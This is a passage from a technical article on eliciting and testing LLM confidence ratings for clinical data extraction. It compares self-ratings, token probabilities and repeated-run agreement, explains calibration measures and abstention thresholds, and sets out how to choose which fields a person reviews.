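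The rest of the prompt also affects the confidence rating. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that if the worked examples in a prompt all carry the same rating, the model's own ratings bunch together, and a very high example rating pushes them towards the top of the scale. Adding praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark raised the average rating (from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 with praise) and weakened the link between the ratings and the model's internal probabilities. A builder who edits any part of the prompt should therefore check the ratings again.

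A rating before the answer and a rating after it measure different things, as *CALIBER* (2026) sets out. In the notation used earlier, with *c* for the source document:

Before: P(right | question, *c*)

After: P(right | reasoning, answer, question, *c*)

A confidence rating given before the answer estimates the chance that the model will get the field right at all, while one given afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, which is what a reviewer needs. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two ratings on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the later one more informative in nearly all settings, usually by a modest amount. The gain was largest in maths, where the working can expose a problem that the question alone does not. Most clinical fields need much less working, so the gain there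 may be small.

The rating can also come from a separate call that shows the model its finished answer and asks only for a rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' ratings of answers presented as their own with ratings of answers presented as the user's, and found that models were overconfident in their own. A builder using a separate call could try presenting the answer as someone else's extraction.

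Each field should have its own rating. A single rating for the document does not show a reviewer which field to check, and its meaning is ambiguous. If a model fills in 20 fields and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The same output could therefore be rated 98 or 67, depending on whether the rating refers to a typical field or to the whole document being right.

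### Three meanings of "confidence"

A high rating could mean that the model read the text correctly, that the text supports the judgement, or that the judgement is true of the patient, and any one of these can hold without the others. A model can read the ten-year-old line "Current smoker, 20 a day" correctly, and the line supports answering "yes" to whether the patient smokes, but the patient may have stopped since. In the invented note, the pneumonia probably has a bacterial cause, but the text supports this only indirectly.

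A prompt can ask about each separately:

> Reading: from 0 to 20, how sure are you that the quote is about this patient at the right time, and that you have not missed a word such as "no" or "suspected"?  
> Support: from 0 to 20, how sure are you that a careful reviewer with only this note would give the same answer? If you answered "not documented", rate how sure you are that the note does not cover this field.  
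> Truth: from 0 to 20, how likely is the answer to be true of the patient, whatever the note contains?

For a registry, it is usually right to ask the model how confident it is that the note supports an answer, rather than how confident it is that the answer is true. A hallucinated answer can correctly get a high rating for truth. If most patients in a clinic do not smoke, an invented "not a smoker" is probably true, even though nothing in the note supports it.

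A test in *Inferring Drug–Gene Relationships in Cancer Using Literature-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the meanings of a confidence rating can be confused. The system retrieves 40 sentences from medical papers, and GPT-4o infers from them whether a cancer drug targets a particular gene. It answers yes, no or undetermined, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers took 50 cases with a known link and 50 without one, and gradually replaced the retrieved sentences with irrelevant ones chosen at random from other research papers.

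When all 40 sentences were irrelevant, GPT-4o answered "undetermined" with low confidence. In cases with a known link, a single relevant sentence typically changed the answer to "targets", and confidence rose with the number of relevant sentences. Cases without a link showed a similar trend.

The confidence level therefore did respond to the evidence. But when every sentence is irrelevant, "undetermined" is the right answer, so a model rating its chance of being right should have been highly confident. Its low confidence makes sense only as a rating of how little evidence there was. In a registry, rating confidence this way would give low ratings to thousands of correct "not documented" answers and send them all to a reviewer. This is why the support question above defines the rating for "not documented" answers.

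The test was also easy because it used random sentences from unrelated papers, which are simple to disregard. A sentence about the patient's mother or a suspected embolism looks relevant, so the result gives little reason to expect a model to report low confidence when it misreads one.

Defining the rating in the prompt may not change it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues told models to make their ratings reflect their internal probabilities, but this did not significantly change the average rating or the correlation between the ratings and those probabilities. A builder who asks the three questions should try them on a few notes where the answers ought to differ, such as one with an outdated smoking history. If the model gives the same number for all three, the extra questions are not worth keeping.

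### Other ways to measure confidence

Builders can also measure confidence without asking the model to rate itself.

One measure is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose each possible answer in the embolism field has a one-letter code, and the model's scores are 4 for "no", 2 for "yes" and 1 for "not documented". The probabilities are then 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model's confidence in "no" is 84%. For an answer several tokens long, such as a date, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't get low confidence merely because of their length.

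The spread of a model's token probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones better than a self-rating. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, had Google's medical model MedGemma sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. A single written confidence rating separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The spread of probabilities at the first meaningful token of the answer did better than any of the written ratings they tried.

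However, many hosted models do not provide these probabilities. Zong and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The measure is also less useful when the model reasons before answering, because once the reasoning reaches an answer, the probability of that answer will be close to 100% even if the reasoning was doubtful.

Another measure is agreement across repeated runs. The builder runs the same prompt ten times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence score. If seven runs answer "no" and three answer "yes", the confidence in "no" is 0.7. In free text, two runs can word the same answer differently, so semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and then measures how widely the probability is spread across the groups.

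Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, compared agreement among repeated answers with self-rated confidence on 150 exam questions, using older GPT models. They collected ten answers to each question, showing the model its previous answers each time to encourage it to vary, and measured agreement by how unevenly the answers were spread over the five options. Agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, while self-ratings did not correlate with accuracy for either model. The comparison is slightly unfair to self-ratings, because the models gave them before answering. Agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently, and GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on about a quarter of the questions it got wrong. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

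The last alternative is to have a second model assess the judgement, as in the support check. The builder can use the probability that this model assigns to the judgement being right, or the share of several models that accept it. This requires at least one more call per field or document, and it helps only where the second model does not make the same mistake as the first.

### How a model produces the number

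A model asked for a confidence rating could make one up on the spot or draw on an evaluation it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found evidence for the second possibility in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, tracing the rating to the model's internal state just after the answer. That state could not depend on the request for a rating, which came later in the prompt. When the researchers replaced that state with one from a question where the model had been less confident, the rating fell, and a state from a more confident case raised it. Other experiments suggested that the model wrote the rating by retrieving an evaluation it had made while processing the answer, rather than by going back to the question and answer.

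That evaluation contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's words. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found only a modest correlation, about 0.3 to 0.4, between written ratings and adjusted answer probabilities in four models on multiple-choice questions. The written ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but both helped predict when a model would abstain.

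Much of this information is lost when the model turns it into a number. Across the settings Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested, the average correlation between the written rating and the answer's probability was only 0.135 on individual questions. They describe the rating as a "lossy channel". If many internal states come out as 9 or 10, nobody can recover the differences from the output. Small models seem to be worst affected. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

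### Whether asking changes the answers

Few experiments test whether asking for a confidence rating reduces errors by itself, and the most direct ones did not use clinical notes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 open models on eight general tasks with and without the request, keeping everything else the same. They found no meaningful difference for the instruction-tuned models, which averaged 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without it on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The models chose from short, fixed answers, so the study doesn't show whether the request affects a model that reasons at length first. Jang and colleagues did find gains, but these came from training rather than from a prompt.

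Asking for confidence ratings in the wrong format can make answers less accurate. When Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma for its three most likely tissue types with probabilities, instead of a single label, accuracy fell by 2.6 points. When they asked for probabilities for all nine types, it fell by another 13 to 15 points. This further drop came from the prompt's instruction to give no commentary, reasoning or chosen answer, not from the longer list. Removing that instruction raised accuracy by about 19 points. Developers often add such instructions so that code can read the output. It is safer to ask for the chosen answer in its own field, with the confidence rating beside it.

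Asking for a rating can also change how often a model abstains. Zong and colleagues had GPT-5 mini answer questions about little-known facts from memory. Their prompt offered points for right answers and for "I don't know", deducted points for wrong answers, included some principles about truthfulness, and asked for a confidence rating. They then removed only the request for a rating.

| Per 100 questions | With the rating request | Without it |
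|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 36 | 18 or 19 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 6 or 7 |
| Abstentions | 44 | 75 |

When asked for a confidence rating, the model gave twice as many right answers but also about three times as many wrong ones, and the rise in wrong answers is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Zong and colleagues made the model guess after each abstention and found that, without the request for a rating, it had withheld many correct answers. They conclude that the rating makes abstention more selective. The extra right answers may justify the extra errors in a quiz, but a registry that cares most about avoiding false entries might prefer to omit the rating. The result comes from one model answering from memory, and a model given the clinical note could behave differently.

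### Telling the model when to abstain

A prompt can also tell the model how confident it must be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

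If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above 0. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With this penalty, answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. At 90%, the expected score is 0. At 80%, it is −1, so the model should abstain.

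Kalai and colleagues designed this for benchmarks and did not test it as a clinical prompt. A version for extraction has to keep "unsure" apart from "not documented", since a model can be quite certain that a note never mentions smoking:

> Fill in a field only if your answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. Otherwise write "unsure". A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "unsure" scores 0. "Not documented" counts as an answer, so use it only when you are sure that the note does not cover the field.

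The arithmetic works only if the model acts on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly do not in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They gave ten models three sets of questions, from school maths to very hard expert questions, and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 10/11, or 91%, and with a penalty of 100 the threshold is 99%. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. GPT-5-mini's ratings on the hardest questions averaged 67%, yet at penalties of 10 or more its decision to answer or abstain matched what its own rating implied only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding changed very little.

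Wang and colleagues then had code apply the threshold to each model's ratings, which improved all ten models' scores on the hardest questions. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Applying the threshold in code does not correct ratings that are too high.

Zong and colleagues also found that the size of the penalty had little effect on GPT-5 mini. With 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 points for abstaining, answering is the better choice only if the chance of being right is above 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 raises that threshold to 99.4%, but the share of wrong answers among those given stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced the share to roughly 29%. The model should then have stopped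 answering, since no answer could earn more than 1 point, yet it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. The reward evidently influenced the model, but not through a calculation of the best strategy.

Models respond better to a threshold stated as a percentage. Kumaran and colleagues told four models to answer a multiple-choice question only if they were more than *T*% confident, and otherwise to pick an option that meant asking for help. The models abstained more often as *T* rose. GPT-4o was more cautious than the instruction required. When its adjusted answer probability was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. The result may differ because Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly, or because they made abstention one of the numbered options.

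The results still depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for the other three models had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A builder can avoid depending on such wording by having the model give both a judgement and a confidence rating, and applying the threshold in code. The builder can then change the threshold without running the notes through the model again.

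## Testing whether the rating tracks errors

Applying a threshold in code is useful only if wrong judgements tend to get lower ratings than right ones. Studies test this on judgements with known answers and summarise the results with three measures. The same ratings can score very well on one measure and very poorly on another.

### Three measures and a worked example

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of fields, *cᵢ* is the rating for field *i* as a fraction from 0 to 1, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong.

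Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Code sorts the fields into bins by rating, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average rating in each bin with the share of judgements that were right:

ECE = Σ (fields in bin / *N*) × |share right in bin − average rating in bin|

The best possible value is 0. An ECE of 0.10 means that the ratings miss the actual accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

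The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared distance between each rating and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower is better here too. A wrong judgement rated 95% adds about 0.90 to the sum, while one rated 50% adds 0.25.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

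AUROC = P(right one rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same)

Suppose a model fills in 1,000 fields, gets 950 right and rates its confidence in each at 95%. All the fields fall into one bin, where the average rating and the accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, which also looks very good. But the ratings are all tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and a reviewer cannot use them to find any of the 50 errors.

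The table compares this with two other sets of ratings for the same 1,000 judgements.

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors in the 100 lowest-rated fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.5 | about 5, by chance |
| Right judgements 60%, wrong ones 50% | 0.405 | 0.1645 | 1 | all 50 |
| 900 fields at 98% (20 wrong), 100 at 70% (30 wrong) | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.76 | 30 |

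The ratings of 60% and 50% are very badly calibrated, but they would be ideal for choosing what to review. Code can also correct them by replacing each rating with the accuracy observed at that rating, much as Vera Zúñiga did with a held-out set of cases. Such an adjustment cannot separate judgements that all have the same rating.

The bottom row is closer to what a good system might achieve. A reviewer who checks a tenth of the fields finds 60% of the errors, but the Brier score is only 0.007 better than when every field gets 95%, because a Brier score depends mostly on accuracy. If a model is right with probability *p* and always gives *p* as its rating, its Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is a useful baseline for published scores. Ratings that score worse than this are further from the truth, taken at face value, than a constant rating of *p* would be, but they may still rank the errors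 well, as the ratings of 60% and 50% do.

ECE can also be low because calibration errors cancel out. If the 1,000 fields include 800 easy ones with 99% accuracy and 200 hard ones with 79%, a uniform rating of 95% is perfectly calibrated overall, although it is 16 points too high for the hard fields. A builder should therefore calculate the measures separately for each kind of field, as far as the number of errors allows.

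### Exam questions and older models

Most medical research on self-rated confidence uses exam questions, which the model answers from what it learned in training. Results for models from 2024 and earlier were poor.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties, made up of 655 originals and two rewordings of each. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, and no model had a gap of more than 6 points. Given how widely GPT-4o's ratings varied, its gap of 5.4 points corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6.

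The weaker models were overconfident. Qwen2-7B, for example, got 46% right with an average confidence of 76%. But some of the best models were underconfident, including GPT-4o, which got 74% right with an average confidence of 63%. This may be because the prompt made each model divide 100% among the four options instead of rating its chosen answer.

GPT-4o's confidence was much higher when it gave an ordinary rating from 0 to 100. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Hamroun, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. All nine consistently rated their confidence above 80, whether or not they were right. Hamroun compared these ratings with the probability each model had assigned to the letter of its answer.

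| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, self-rating | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 56.5% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

These were the most and least accurate of the nine, and the answer probability did better for all of them. With GPT-4o, reviewing every answer rated below 92 would have caught 74% of the errors, but 34% of the right answers would also have been reviewed. Using the probability instead would have caught 87% of the errors and sent 21% of the right answers for review. Both thresholds are the best ones for these questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

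Hamroun's Brier scores show why the choice of comparison matters. GPT-4o's self-ratings scored 0.10, which is much better than Phi-3-Mini's 0.42 but about the same as a constant rating of 89% would have scored.

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, 2025; published in *npj Gut and Liver* in 2026) tested 48 models in a single specialty, using 300 questions in the style of a board exam. Even the best-calibrated models, o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had AUROCs of only about 0.6. Their Brier scores were 0.15 to 0.2, which a model with 72% to 82% accuracy could match by giving every answer a confidence rating equal to its overall accuracy.

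Many papers report only how often wrong answers carried high confidence, and that figure is easy to misread. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o rated 67 of its 71 wrong answers (94%) at 8 or more out of 10, but it also rated 99% of its right answers that high. Only five of its 237 answers got less than 8, and four of those were wrong. A low rating was therefore a good warning, but it was too rare to catch most of the errors.

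### Exam questions and newer models

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-rated confidence with how often their answers agreed across repeated runs. It used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site, each with ultrasound images and sometimes other scans. Every model answered each case 20 times and rated its confidence in each answer.

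They also tested a score that combines the two methods by multiplying an answer's share of the runs by its average rating. If 12 of the 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. The highest-scoring option becomes the answer, and its score becomes the confidence.

| Model | AUROC, one self-rating | AUROC, share of runs that agree | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
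| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Han and colleagues favour the combined score because only it was significantly associated with accuracy for all four models. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.1, and the combined score clearly beats a single self-rating only for Gemini. For Claude, one self-rating did at least as well as 20 runs. Builders would have to test their particular model before deciding whether to pay for repeated runs.

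None of the three newer models beat a constant rating with a single self-rating. GPT-5 got 67% right, so a constant rating would have had a Brier score of 0.22, and its self-ratings scored 0.23. The combined score did better for GPT-5 (0.185) and Gemini (0.163), but not for Claude (0.259). Some of that improvement is arithmetic, because multiplying two fractions gives a smaller number, which helps any overconfident model.

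Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested what happens to the rating when no good answer is available. They gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, first in the usual form and then with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only option counted as right.

| Model | Accuracy, usual form | ECE, usual form | Chose "insufficient information" | ECE, right answer removed |
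|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.040 | 19.2% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.119 | 38.2% | 0.486 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 0.489 | 23.8% | 0.760 |

In the usual form, GPT-5's ratings were clearly better than the older models'. They averaged 81%, slightly below its accuracy. Only 3.4% of its answers were both wrong and rated above 80%, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4o's. About four fifths of GPT-5's errors were rated 80% or lower, compared with only about a sixth of GPT-4o's.

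Removing the right answer from the options lowered GPT-5's average confidence rating to 69%, but its accuracy fell much further. The test is a little unfair, because each question still contained all the information needed to answer it, and a model that knew the right answer had no truthful option to choose. Choosing the nearest alternative is still an error, but a different one from failing to notice that a note never mentions smoking.

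GPT-5's ECE of 0.600 also suggests a problem more relevant to extraction, which is low confidence in correct answers. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average rating minus its accuracy, which here would be 0.499. The higher figure means that in some bins GPT-5 was right more often than its ratings implied, so it must have chosen "insufficient information" with low confidence in a fair number of cases. GPT-4o likewise gave low confidence to correct "undetermined" answers in Lai and colleagues' test with irrelevant sentences.

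Tahermazandarani and colleagues also warned the models that clinical details might be incomplete. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average rating by only about 1 point.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing information more directly. The researchers took 583 cases from three datasets and had Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 make a diagnosis from 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the patient's information. They compared 27 ways of measuring confidence. GPT-4.1's average self-rating and accuracy rose together as the information increased, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on all three datasets.

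Each of those correlations rests on only six points, one for each amount of information. They show that GPT-4.1 was more confident when it had more information, but not that its ratings could distinguish wrong diagnoses from correct ones among patients with equally complete information. Self-ratings distinguished correct from wrong diagnoses better than the other kinds of measure on two datasets of doctor-patient conversations, but did poorly on exam cases, where agreement across repeated runs was best.

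Ren and colleagues also explain why word probabilities, which worked well for Hamroun, can fail when the model writes out a diagnosis. In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but once that was written the rest were nearly certain, which raised the average to 0.754. Giving each possible answer a one-letter code avoids this problem, but does not work for fields where the model writes a drug name or diagnosis as free text.

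### Ratings for judgements about a supplied text

Unlike an exam question, an extraction task gives the model the text containing the answer, if there is one. Two studies of extraction report very different calibration errors.

In *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, Jeon and Lee (2025) had two open models find the sentences in 50 trial papers that address items on the CONSORT checklist, which lists what a trial report should contain. The models explained their reasoning, copied out the relevant sentences and rated their confidence. The ECE was 0.777 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.742 for its medical version, MedGemma 27B. Vera Zúñiga reports an ECE of 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5's self-rated extractions from emergency notes.

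Jeon and Lee's figures mainly reflect how they scored the answers. They measured how closely the copied sentences overlapped with those chosen by experts, using a strict similarity threshold, rather than marking each judgement right or wrong. A model that copied one good sentence where the experts had chosen several could therefore get a low score for a reasonable answer. The average score was 0.062 for Gemma and 0.089 for MedGemma, while average confidence was 83.9% and 83.1%. Subtracting the scores from the confidence gives 0.777 and 0.742, exactly the reported expected calibration errors (ECE), so the ECE adds no information here beyond the two averages.

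The task was also harder than necessary. Jeon and Lee gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which often cover little more than the introduction and methods, so some of the experts' sentences were probably missing from the input. Judging by the printed outputs, some prompts also did not explain the checklist items. Item 3a concerns trial design, but in different outputs the models treated it as eligibility criteria, the handling of missing data, or enrolment.

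Confidence of 84% is still too high for a model that has to guess what the question means. The ratings were also only weakly related to the overlap scores, with rank correlations of 0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for MedGemma. Changing the prompt changed the ratings without clearly changing the overlap. When Jeon and Lee added worked examples, MedGemma's average confidence rose from 81% to 94%, while Gemma's fell from 90% to 70%. A confidence threshold chosen for one prompt or model could easily be wrong for another.

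Vera Zúñiga's ECE has the opposite weakness, because it comes from a task with very few errors. It also covers only the findings that Haiku marked as present or absent, not those it marked "unknown". The study gives no AUROC, but its counts of the errors a clinician would catch at each threshold allow a rough estimate.

| Clinician confirms values rated below | Haiku: confirmations | Haiku: errors caught | Qwen: confirmations | Qwen: errors caught |
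|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 9 | 142 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 989 | 19 | 763 | 6 |

The AUROC is about 0.73 for the Haiku values that the clinician checked at the table's highest threshold, if all but the 18 lowest-rated are treated as tied. Haiku was therefore doing more than rating everything near 100%. Its self-ratings also identified errors more efficiently than Qwen's word probabilities, the reverse of Hamroun's result. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the models differed and there were few errors.

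*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real radiology reports from a Boston hospital. A model wrote ten questions that a patient might ask about each report, and GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them. The prompt instructed each model to identify the relevant parts of the report and explain its reasoning before answering, then rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

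Accuracy ranged from 83.9% for GPT-4o mini to 94.9% for Grok. Across the models, 131 answers had clinically significant errors. GPT-4o mini rated 94% of its answers with such errors 8 or higher, Claude 62% and Grok 100%, so a reviewer who checked only answers rated below 8 would have missed all of Grok's.

As with the nursing exam, judging how well the ratings separate good answers from bad ones also requires knowing what share of good answers got high ratings. Claude's lower figure could mean that it was better at spotting its own errors or more cautious in general. The questions also went beyond extraction. Accuracy was 98.1% when patients asked what a term meant and 82.3% when they asked how certain the diagnosis was. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did most of the grading, though it agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200 answers.

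The closest result for extraction from real hospital records is Ahsan and colleagues' AUROC above 0.9, but it came from word probabilities rather than self-ratings.

### Why the calibration errors differ so much

Comparing the studies suggests that accuracy explains much of the gap. The last column shows the ECE each model would have had if it had rated its confidence at 95% every time.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 95% |
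|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in synthetic notes | Haiku 4.5 | 99.4% of final risk categories | 0.014 | about 0.04 |
| Exam questions | GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.119 | 0.17 |
| Ultrasound cases | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.21 |
| Ultrasound cases | GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.28 |
| Exam questions | Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 0.489 | 0.45 |
| Ultrasound cases | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.46 |
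| CONSORT sentences | Gemma 3 27B | 0.062 (overlap score) | 0.777 | 0.89 |

Calibration error rises as accuracy falls, in nearly the same order as if every answer had been rated 95%. A model that always gives high ratings will look well calibrated on an easy task and badly calibrated on a hard one, even if its ratings don't separate correct answers from errors on either. The same system could therefore have an ECE of 0.014 on easy fields and 0.2 on hard ones.

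Results also depend on the model. GPT-5 did clearly better than a fixed rating on both of its tasks, while Gemini and Mistral did not. But choosing a better model is not enough, since GPT-5's ECE was more than four times as high on the ultrasound cases as on the exam questions. The prompts also differed between those studies, so difficulty may not explain all of the increase.

Clean notes probably made Haiku's task easier. Vera Zúñiga's system also changed any finding without an exact quote to "unknown", which may have removed some of the worst judgements before anyone measured calibration. On the messier published case reports in the same study, Haiku's extracted values agreed with the benchmark's 86% of the time, and only 73% for the HEART score. If its ratings had stayed near the top of the scale, the ECE against those labels would have been well above 0.1. Some of the disagreement comes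 from errors in the benchmark's labels, so a fair test would need corrected labels.

The newest models whose self-ratings these studies tested came out in late 2025. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on the same exam questions suggests that later models will improve further, but Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC was only 0.53, so any improvement needs to be measured rather than assumed.

### Whether a quote makes the rating more accurate or only higher

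When the model gives its quote before its rating, the rating depends on the quote as well. In the notation used earlier, it becomes an estimate of:

P(right | quote, answer, question, *c*)

Quoting evidence first could help the rating track errors. If the best quote the model can find to support a "yes" for diabetes is "Mother has type 2 diabetes", the weak evidence might lower its confidence. But a genuine quote can also make a wrong answer look well supported, as "Pulmonary embolism suspected on arrival" does in the invented note. Quoting would then raise the ratings for both right and wrong judgements.

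Suppose a model's ratings without quotes average 90 for right judgements and 80 for wrong ones, and with quotes they average 97 and 95. The ratings with quotes may be better calibrated if the model is right 97% of the time, but the gap between ratings for right and wrong judgements, which would help a reviewer find errors, has shrunk from 10 points to 2.

None of the studies described here compared ratings from the same prompt with and without a required quote. Shin and colleagues, Jeon and Lee, and Vera Zúñiga always made the model point to or copy its evidence. In their contract study, Nayakanti and colleagues tested versions with and without quotes, but asked for a confidence score only in the version with quotes. Requiring evidence does not guarantee useful ratings, since Grok identified its sources in the radiology reports and still rated all of its most serious errors at 8 or higher.

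Ren and colleagues' method, MedConf, comes closest to a positive result. After the model makes a diagnosis, the system retrieves passages about that disease from medical references, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms. The model then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and cites the relevant statement if there is one. It rates its confidence only after this step. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the model rates its confidence at only 30.

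With Llama-3.1 on one dataset, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes some weak methods, so the advantage over the best of them must be smaller. MedConf also adds medical references and a checklist, and either could explain the gain without the quoted statements. Unlike an ordinary evidence-first prompt, though, it makes the model look for missing or contradictory evidence as well as supporting evidence, which could matter. A builder could adapt this for extraction by asking the model, before it rates its confidence, whether anything in the note conflicts with the answer.

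A direct test of how quoting affects the rating would use three versions of the prompt on the same notes. The first would ask for a judgement and a rating, the second would add a quote before the rating, and the third would add both a quote and a search for conflicting text. The builder could keep the judgements the same by fixing them in advance and asking only for the rating in a separate call. The comparison should report the average rating for right judgements, the average for wrong ones, and the AUROC, because the overall average can rise even if the ratings don't track errors any better.

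Such a test needs enough errors, and adding easy fields does little to help. With 50 errors among 1,000 fields, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. With 10 errors among 200 fields, the margin is about ±0.15, too wide to tell a useful rating from a nearly useless one. A system that is right 99% of the time would need about 5,000 fields to produce 50 errors. Adding difficult notes would produce them sooner, but the ECE and Brier score would then describe performance on that harder mix rather than on the system's everyday work.

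## Choosing what a person reviews

A confidence rating, even one with a good AUROC, saves work only once someone decides which fields a person will check. That decision depends on how likely each field is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much work it takes to check.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a field has a probability *p* of being wrong, an uncorrected error costs *C*, and a check costs *R*. Accepting the field costs *p* × *C* on average. Checking it costs *R*, provided the reviewer corrects any error. The field therefore deserves review when:

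*p* × *C* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R*/*C*

This is a form of Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the general rule is to decline when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 5%, fields with an 8% and a 30% chance of error both go to review.

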